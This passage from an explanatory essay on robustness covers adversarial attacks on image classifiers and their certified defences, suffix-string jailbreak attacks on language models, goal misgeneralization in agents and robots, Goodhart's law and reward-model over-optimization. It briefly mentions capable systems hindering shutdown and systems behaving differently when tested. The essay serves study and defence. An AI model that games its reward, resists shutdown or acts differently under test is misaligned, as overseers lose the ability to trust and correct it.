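$$d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x)\qquad\text{for every input }x'.$$

In words, every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets the same label as $x$. These inputs form a ball around $x$. With the L-infinity norm, the ball is a box, because each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. A common benchmark setting is $\varepsilon=8/255$, which lets each brightness value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 change by up to 8, or about 3% of the range.

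To score a classifier as a whole, researchers use its robust accuracy. This is the probability that a random test input $X$ with true label $Y$ gets the right label and keeps it throughout the ball:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[f(X)=Y\ \text{and}\ f\ \text{is}\ \varepsilon\text{-robust at}\ X\big].$$

With $\varepsilon=0$, robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy. It takes the worst case over changes to each image but averages over the images. A classifier with a robust accuracy of 75% fails on a quarter of the images, and an attacker who can choose the image will choose one of those. Averaging has the advantage of allowing for the borderline images that Hornischer's theorem makes unavoidable, since they only lower the score.

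### How tiny changes add up

Suppose the drone's camera takes a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and labels the image "landing pad" if the score is positive. Suppose also that every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and that one picture of a pad scores 1.5.

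An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02. Changing one pixel moves the score by at most $0.02\times0.01=0.0002$, which is negligible. But an attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten all the others. The 10,000 changes together then lower the score by 2, which flips the label.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, the score typically moves by about $0.0002\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.02$, a hundredth as much as in the attack. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the worst change moves the score by $\varepsilon mn$, while the effect of a random change grows only with the square root of $n$. Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed this explanation, tested it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when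 each pixel could move by 0.25.

A deep network has no single list of weights that shows which way to move each pixel, but an attacker can use the gradient of the loss instead. The loss is a number used in training that is large when the network is wrong, and the gradient gives its slope with respect to each pixel. Moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss is the worst possible change of that size for a linear classifier. For a deep network it is an approximation that takes little compute, and it made one such network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

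That success doesn't show that deep networks fail for the same reason as linear ones. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is nearly linear around an input and found it false. The network passed through many linear pieces between an ordinary image and its altered version, more than it did in a random direction. The sum above is exact for linear classifiers but at best partly explains why deep ones fail.

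### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this, and the error rate on images altered by their one-step method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on images with random noise of the same size instead, the error rate was still 86.2%, as expected if the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimum over a maximum:

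$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ is the true label, $\delta$ is a change to the image, $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $L$ is the loss. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change that most increases the network's loss on this image. In the outer minimization, the defender looks for weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

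Training alternates between the inner search and the outer update. For each image, the search starts at a random point in the box, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. If a pixel started at 0.50 and the limit is 0.02, a step that would take it to 0.523 ends at 0.52. The outer update then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, as it would for an ordinary training image. The next round needs a new search because the weights have changed and the old alteration may no longer be the worst.

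If the inner search found the maximum, a low loss would rule out every attack in $S$, but the search provides no way to check that it did. For a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the box has $2^{3072}$ corners, and the loss has many separate peaks inside it. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks could exist.

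The highest loss the search finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the search stops at a point with a loss of 0.4 and never visits one with a loss of 5, training uses the first point and nothing in the procedure reveals the second. Adversarial training can therefore make a network more robust, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because that would require an upper bound on the worst case, such as the one the small-gain theorem gives.

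Adversarial training has made networks more robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' network labelled 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models. The best on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at $\varepsilon=8/255$, but the average over the 98 models in that category is only 53%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the average is 47%, with each pixel allowed to change half as much. All these gains in robustness came with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

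### Measured and proved robustness

Bunzel's figures come from a standard battery of four attacks. Such a measurement can only err on the high side, because a stronger attack might succeed where these four failed. Proofs err on the low side, since a method may fail to find a proof for a label that is in fact safe. *LiST* (2026) therefore uses the two together to bracket the true value:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

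Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attacks flip 200 of those labels, and a prover certifies 500 others. The remaining 200 are neither flipped nor certified, so the robust accuracy is between 50% and 70%.

Brau and colleagues point out that a model can be robust even if no one can prove it, and that an easily certified model need not be robust. The linear classifier above is an example of the second case. Its pad picture scores 1.5, and a change of $\varepsilon$ per pixel can lower the score by at most $100\varepsilon$, so no change below 0.015 per pixel can flip the label. This certificate is exact and takes one division to compute, but it falls short of the 0.02 that the drone needs.

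### Complete verification

Given a network, an input and a radius, a complete verifier always either proves that the network assigns the same label to every input within that radius or returns one that it labels differently.

Many networks use ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If we fix which case applies to each ReLU, the network becomes a linear function, and standard software can quickly check whether any input in the box changes the label. But $n$ ReLUs have $2^n$ combinations of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method for NP-complete problems stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

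A verifier does not always have to check every combination, though. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and so about $10^{90}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The tool examined only a small fraction of these and proved, for instance, that the networks never give the all-clear when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

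Verifiers avoid checking most of the combinations by computing bounds. Suppose one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and a second between 0.1 and 0.3. A ReLU that receives twice the first minus the second gets a number between 0.5 and 1.1, which is always positive, so only one case is possible. Another ReLU receives the first minus the second minus 0.2, which lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so both cases are possible. The verifier carries such bounds through to the output. If they show that the current label always scores highest, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier splits a ReLU that could be in either case and computes tighter bounds for each case. A method that stops before splitting is faster but conservative, because its bounds can be too loose to prove that the label never changes, even when that is true.

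The best current tools combine bounds and splitting in this way and run on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, a "vibe-coded" tool called Vibecheck, solved 3,108. The problems include a network of 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The competition's two vision transformers have only two and three layers and label about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly. Their allowed change is 1/255 per value, an eighth of the usual benchmark limit. The paper still describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

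These proofs are also only as reliable as the software that produces them. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying it. The winner did so once, and another tool did so 955 times. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds at every step, which can change its answer when two labels are almost tied. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require each tool to output a proof that other software can check.

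### Randomized smoothing

Another approach is to replace the classifier with one that is easier to reason about. Take any classifier $f$, add random noise to the image many times over, and let the noisy copies vote. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the winning label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The noise is Gaussian, independent from pixel to pixel, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the winning label's share of the vote and $p_B$ the runner-up's. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same label to every image within L2 distance

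$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. With two labels, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the formula shrinks to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma=0.5$ and 95% of the noisy copies come out as "landing pad", then $R=0.5\times1.645\approx0.82$.

The proof is based on the worst $f$ that gives the label a share $p_A$ of the vote on the original image. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The label loses the most votes if all the inputs that $f$ labels differently lie on the side the cloud moves towards, behind a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, so the worst $f$ is a linear classifier. Even then the label keeps a share of $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.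 In the example, a shift of 0.5 leaves the pad with 74% of the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't guarantee any larger radius.

This argument doesn't depend on how $f$ works internally, so it applies to networks of any size. However, the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so one has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies of the input, which leaves a small probability, chosen in advance, that the certificate is wrong.

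A radius of 0.82 is also small. Changing every pixel of the drone's 10,000-pixel picture by 0.02 gives an L2 distance of $0.02\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=2$. To cover that distance with $\sigma=0.5$, the pad would need 99.997% of the vote. Establishing that share with 95% confidence would take nearly 100,000 noisy copies, all with the same label. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, but only 19% at a radius of 2. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant give a certificate from a single run, without sampling. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends that method to networks with billions of parameters.

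### Stable does not mean correct

All of these certificates apply to the label the classifier gives, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the drone's camera is pointing at the neighbour's red trampoline, and 99% of the noisy copies are classified as "landing pad". Smoothing with $\sigma=0.5$ certifies this label out to a radius of 1.16, which is larger than the radius for the real pad. The certificate is valid even though the label is wrong and the drone lands on the trampoline.

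Certified accuracy on a test set takes correctness into account because the test images are labelled, but there is no label to compare the output with when the model is in use. As Brau and colleagues note, certifying correctness then would require the model to have access to the correct label, and no current method comes close to that.

### Prompts have no agreed distance

A small pixel limit keeps the correct label the same, so any change in the model's label counts as an error. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the new label would be correct.

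There is no obvious way to measure how small a change to text is. Inserting the word "not" changes very few characters but may reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Jailbreaks pose a more basic problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so there is no original input to stay close to and no reason to limit how much an attacker changes. Researchers therefore usually let attackers write any prompt they like.

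The preserved property is also vague, because deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, whereas whether an image has kept its label is a matter of fact. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, and many such set-ups count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. Rando and colleagues conclude that defences have little hope of principled foundations without a formal goal or a bounded set of changes. They add that robustness to small changes in images, a toy problem by comparison, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

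### Model size, attack compute and adversarial training

Researchers can still measure how robustness varies with the attacker's and the defender's effort. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues tested two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They used six classification tasks with definite answers, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive, and one task that tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. All three of their attacks add a short string to the text. One chooses the string at random, and the other two search for an effective one. The attack success rate is the share of texts that the model got right before the attack and wrong after it.

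Increasing a model's size alone did not reliably protect it from attack. On film reviews, the same attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack was more successful at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. When models judged which of two words was longer, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, which Howe and colleagues attributed to the models' earlier safety training.

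Extra effort by the attacker had a much steadier effect. Howe and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of the compute spent, that is, the number of arithmetic operations. With success rate $\rho$ and compute $\kappa$, this means

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, the task and the attack. If $a$ were 0.5, a hundred times the compute would multiply the odds by ten, and a success rate of 1% would become about 9%.

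This suggests another way to bound attacks, by the resources they use instead of how far they move the input. For example, one could claim that attacks using less than a given amount of resources succeed less than 2% of the time. Cryptographers make claims of this kind, and Mądry and colleagues drew the same comparison for images. But a curve fitted to attacks people have already tried may not hold for a better one. Rando and colleagues report that people still found stronger attacks by hand than automated searches did.

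In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. On the spam task, adversarial training with only 0.001% of the compute originally used to train a Pythia model reduced the success rate of a fixed-budget attack from 50% to under 10%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute, because each round used more.

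All the training attacks put the string at the end of the text, and the protection carried over unevenly to other positions. When Howe and colleagues moved the string to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or not at all. With the string at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect any model.

Attackers currently have the advantage. At every model size tested, doubling the compute used for adversarial training increased the compute an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate by less than a factor of two. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that the advantage could eventually shift to defenders if the trend continues. They are extrapolating from classifiers with one kind of defence. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the compute needed to break chat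 models, only partly supports their suggestion. Larger Qwen2.5 models took more compute to attack, but their resistance to jailbreaks did not necessarily improve to match, and the benefit of size varied between attacks.

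## Alignment: keeping the intended goal in new situations and under stronger optimization

Anyone who knows the right label can see when an attack has made a classifier mislabel an image. A wrong goal is harder to catch, because a system with one may behave exactly as intended in familiar situations. Two kinds of change can expose the wrong goal, and alignment researchers speak of robustness to both. The first is a new situation, as when the delivery company expanded to a town with blue pads. The second is stronger optimization, where the system, or the process that trains it, gets better at finding whatever scores highest while the situation stays the same.

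### Skill and goal as separate dimensions

Mikulik's proposal to track capabilities and alignment separately means that robustness has two dimensions. Suppose the delivery drone makes 100 flights in the new town. Strong wind often makes it return to the depot with its parcel, so it reaches the place it is heading for on only 40 flights. The engineers improve its handling of wind, and now it gets there on 95. If the drone is heading for customers, deliveries rise from 40 to 95, but if it is heading for red objects, the number of parcels left on trampolines rises from 40 to 95 and customers still get nothing.

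In the bad case, the drone makes zero deliveries both before and after the improvement, so a test that counts deliveries doesn't show that things got worse. For Mikulik, this is why more robustness is not always better. The greater worry is that systems far more capable than a drone might use their skills to hinder attempts to shut them down. A commenter on Mikulik's note expects capability failures to become rarer and alignment failures to become worse as models grow. If so, the distinction between the two axes will matter more over time.

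### The coin that moved

Goal misgeneralization was still a conjecture when Mikulik wrote. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first examples in trained agents. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent was a neural network whose only input was the pixels on the screen. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

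Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. In their slides, they compare this with a capability failure in the same game, which they caused by changing the contrast of the picture the agent sees.

In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up coins that happened to lie in its way and otherwise kept moving right. It got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, which could be mistaken for partial success without the baseline agent's 55.50% for comparison. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

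Agents pursued the coin much more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in 2% of the training levels, and higher percentages helped further. An agent that ignored the coin would have missed it on at most one training level in fifty, so a small penalty was enough to improve the agents' behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level produced an agent that went for coins anywhere. Training on 100,000 different layouts had not achieved this, because "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in all of them.

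Other games needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then trained others with the cheese placed within increasingly large regions around that corner. The agents kept relying on location unless the region was quite large, so there is no general figure for how much variety is enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on the situations in which a policy falls furthest short of the best possible result.

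The proxy goal can also be a means to the intended one. In another maze game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys helped them earn more reward. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, they collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

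### Goals left over from earlier training

Many systems go through several rounds of training with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this affects an agent's goal. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one round of training, and the other 96 had a second, usually with a different object. Brown and Young then put each agent into mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 trials for each of 276 pairs of objects. Some pairs included colours and shapes that no agent had met in training.

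Nothing in the training had asked the agents to choose between objects, so their choices might have been erratic. Instead, Brown and Young could summarise most of an agent's choices by giving each object a single score $s$:

$$\Pr(\text{A before B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}} .$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This is decent evidence that the agents had something like stable preferences in situations far from their training.

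Those preferences depended on the whole training history. A preference for the first object's features persisted after the second round, even if the second object didn't share them, and reversing the order of the two rounds could change the outcome considerably. The most recent reward is therefore not enough to predict what an agent will pursue. It is also hard to guess which feature an agent will pick up. Shape usually mattered more than colour for Brown and Young's agents, but when an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find yellow lines had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young developed a method that predicts preferences from the training history with only a few parameters, but so far they have tested it only in these mazes.

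### Robots that fetch the wrong object

Something similar happens in robots that follow written instructions. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. They changed only which object the instruction named, for instance from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, with both in view and within reach. In simulation, the robot went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the network, and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, the two networks tested went for the original object in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials. The robots handled the wrong object competently and usually completed the original task.

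In the two networks that Jiang, Cao and colleagues examined more closely, a simple linear classifier could identify the requested object from their internal activity almost perfectly, so they still held this information. Instructions also affected behaviour. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a random sentence, one network's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. But the name of the new object rarely determined what the arm reached for, and the study does not establish why.

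The training data offer a likely explanation. If a scene always comes with the same task, a robot can learn what to do from the picture alone. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot network trained without any instructions, which succeeded on 44.6% of tasks, against 47.8% for one that had them. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) derives a limit on how much a network loses by ignoring instructions. Write $a$ for the action, $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Then

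$$H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)\;\le\;H(\ell\mid v).$$

The left side is the extra training loss of the best policy that uses only the image. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. The inequality holds because an instruction can't remove more uncertainty about the action than there was about the instruction. If each scene comes with only one instruction, ignoring it adds no loss. If a second instruction accompanies the scene 1% of the time, ignoring instructions adds at most 0.056 to the loss, whereas with two equally common instructions it can add up to 0.69.

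### Can anyone tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill?

This account has so far assumed that behaviour can be divided into a skill and a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine this division. They were writing about inferring what people want, but the argument applies to any agent. Let $R$ be a reward function, and let the planner $p$ be whatever turns it into a policy, $\pi=p(R)$. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One example is the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

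Three explanations fit every flight of the drone that delivers parcels to the trampoline. Its goal may be to reach red objects, and it flies well. Its goal may be to reach customers, but it mistakes everything red for a customer's pad. Or its goal may be to keep parcels off trampolines, and it reliably picks the worst action for that goal.

Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the agent's policy $\pi$ does not identify its true reward. Any pair that produces $\pi$ must contain enough information to specify $\pi$, so it can't be much simpler than $\pi$. But given $\pi$, a few more lines of code define a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. This pair is therefore among the simplest that fit. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given also reproduces $\pi$,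 with a pair about as simple as the original. Watching the agent for longer does not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the complete policy. They conclude that inferring the reward requires assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation can supply.

A reader raised this problem in a comment on Mikulik's note. The reply was that people have more evidence than a record of behaviour, and can often tell the two kinds of failure apart by trying different prompts or some further training. Later experiments mostly support this.

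In CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the end wall" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. Langosco and colleagues tested which fit better by making the wall permeable. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, as expected if it had learned to move right. The experiment also showed that one agent can contain two different proxies. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference.

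In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave three robot-control networks new instructions in familiar scenes, then repeated the instructions after removing the object that the robots had learned to handle there. Average success rose from 20% to 40%. In many of the original failures, the robot could apparently do the new task but went for the old object. They also ran a network twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerated the difference between the two proposed movements. With no further training, the robot touched the requested object in 40.5% of trials instead of 30.8%, and completed the task in 16.8% instead of 13.2%. Most attempts still failed, so lack of skill was also part of the problem.

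Taking an object off the table only gives us more behaviour to observe, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds however much behaviour we observe. The experiment separates skill from goal only if we assume that removing the object does not make the robot more skilful. That assumption is reasonable, though a less cluttered table may also make the task easier. The experiments also assume that a system does not recognise a test and behave differently in it.

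Langosco and colleagues turned assumptions of this kind into a formal test. Given an agent's path, they compare the probability that it was pursuing one of a list of possible goals with the probability that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. If the first is higher and the agent still earns little reward, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. But they constructed these paths by hand, and they acknowledge that in a richer environment a sensible list of goals is hard to draw up and the computation quickly becomes infeasible.

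### Goodhart's law

A drone can also fail in its home town. Suppose the company cannot check every delivery, so it rewards the drone whenever a customer's doorbell camera registers a parcel. On ordinary routes, this proxy reward closely matches real deliveries. But a planner that searches millions of routes may find one that earns the reward without delivering the parcel, by carrying it past the camera and on to the next house.

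Economists encountered this problem first. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later, more familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

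*Embedded Agency* distinguishes four mechanisms, and they differ in how much harm they do. *Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest. Suppose the score equals true quality $X$ plus an unrelated error $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among options with a score of $s$, the average quality is

$$\mathbb E[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)} .$$

If quality and error vary equally, an option that scores 4 has an average quality of only 2, but options with higher scores are still better on average. This relationship can fail if large errors are more common than the normal distribution implies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives conditions under which quality falls as the score rises among the top scorers.

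In *extremal* Goodhart, the link between score and quality holds in the ordinary range but breaks down beyond it. A chatbot's answers may improve with length up to a few paragraphs and get worse after that. In *causal* Goodhart, score and quality are correlated, but raising the score does not itself improve quality. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the measure, as when a drone shows the parcel to the camera because it has worked out what the camera is for.

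### Robustness to scale

Garrabrant distinguished three ways in which a change in capability can break a safety proposal. A proposal is robust to *scaling up* if it does not rely on the AI system being too weak to cause trouble. One test is to imagine that the system fully maximizes whatever it is optimizing for. Suppose the engineers forbid the drone to fly over any garden except the customer's, to keep it away from the neighbour's trampoline. The rule works only until the planner finds a way to drop parcels onto the trampoline from above the street.

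A proposal lacks robustness to *scaling down* if it works only when the system is nearly perfect. Garrabrant's example is an AI system that does only what it predicts people would approve of. This is safe if the predictions are perfect, but if they are slightly wrong and some build on others, the errors can multiply until the system is optimizing for something that looks random. Since a weak system can't be expected to do everything a perfect one would, Garrabrant asks only that it fail gracefully.

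Robustness to *relative scale* matters when one part of a system checks another. If one part proposes plans and another looks for flaws in them, a proposer that becomes much stronger than the checker may find plans with flaws that the checker misses. One commenter doubts that this is as fundamental as the other two, because parts trained in the same way will usually be about equally strong. The experiments on language models under attack give some reason for concern, though, because the attacker's resource needs rose more slowly than the defender's.

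### Measuring over-optimization

Researchers can measure milder versions of the scaling up in Garrabrant's thought experiment. To train a chatbot, developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict these preferences, and train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as one pushes this score higher. Because human judgements are expensive, they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used preference labels from this model to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers from the language model and keeps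 the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce answers that score higher.

As a measure of optimization pressure they used the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed these curves:

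$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the proxy. In both cases the true score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If, for illustration, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, choosing among about 150 answers gives the highest true score, and choosing among 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

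Since regressional Goodhart alone can't make quality fall, Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the answers became less like those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so one could optimize against them for longer before quality fell. The size of the language model made little difference to where quality peaked, although they tried only two sizes. They also expected no adversarial behavior from models as weak as theirs, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

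*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits newer methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimization in all the main approaches, including those that only select among finished answers.

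Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of additional preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the improvement in true quality that $M$ comparisons can support is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The reason is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about any others. The most one can hope for is to pick the best of the relevant ones, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. The formula also suggests how far to optimize, which is until $K$ is about $\log(pM)$. Five hundred times as much data justifies raising $K$ by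 only about 6.

Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$ and 57.1% for one in $M$. The results for the larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. The formula gives an upper limit on peak quality but does not describe the fall after the peak.

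### The two claims in full

| | New situations | Stronger optimization |
|---|---|---|
| **Preserved property** | Pursuit of the intended goal, whatever happens to skill | True quality, as the proxy score rises |
| **Set of allowed changes** | In experiments: any reachable position for the coin, any other visible object in the instruction. In general: no list | More answers to choose from, more training, a more capable system |
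| **Standard** | Average over test situations | Average over prompts in experiments; full maximization in Garrabrant's thought experiment |
| **Source of the change** | Nature, or whoever puts the system to a new use | The system's own search, or the process that trains it |

Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an agent keeps its intended goal in new situations, or how much those situations differ from training. They can count how often an agent reaches each of two objects, but only after deciding which rival goals to test. They also have no unit for how much a new town differs from a training town, as they do for a change in a pixel or an error in a parcel's weight.

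Laboratory experiments can measure true quality because a reward model stands in for people. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. Optimization pressure also has no common unit. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, and a small, well-aimed change to a model can alter its behaviour more than a large change in an irrelevant direction. A KL limit that was safe for one training method may therefore be unsafe for another.

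## Bounds on amplification, from feedback loops to neural networks

Gain has a clear meaning wherever one can measure the size of what goes into a system and of what comes out. This makes it the easiest part of control theory to apply to neural networks, where it goes by the name of the Lipschitz constant. One detail differs. A control engineer compares the size of an output with the size of its input, while someone defending a classifier takes two inputs, the original image $x$ and an altered image $x'$, and asks how far apart their outputs can be. The Lipschitz constant of a network $F$ is the smallest $L$ for which

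$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

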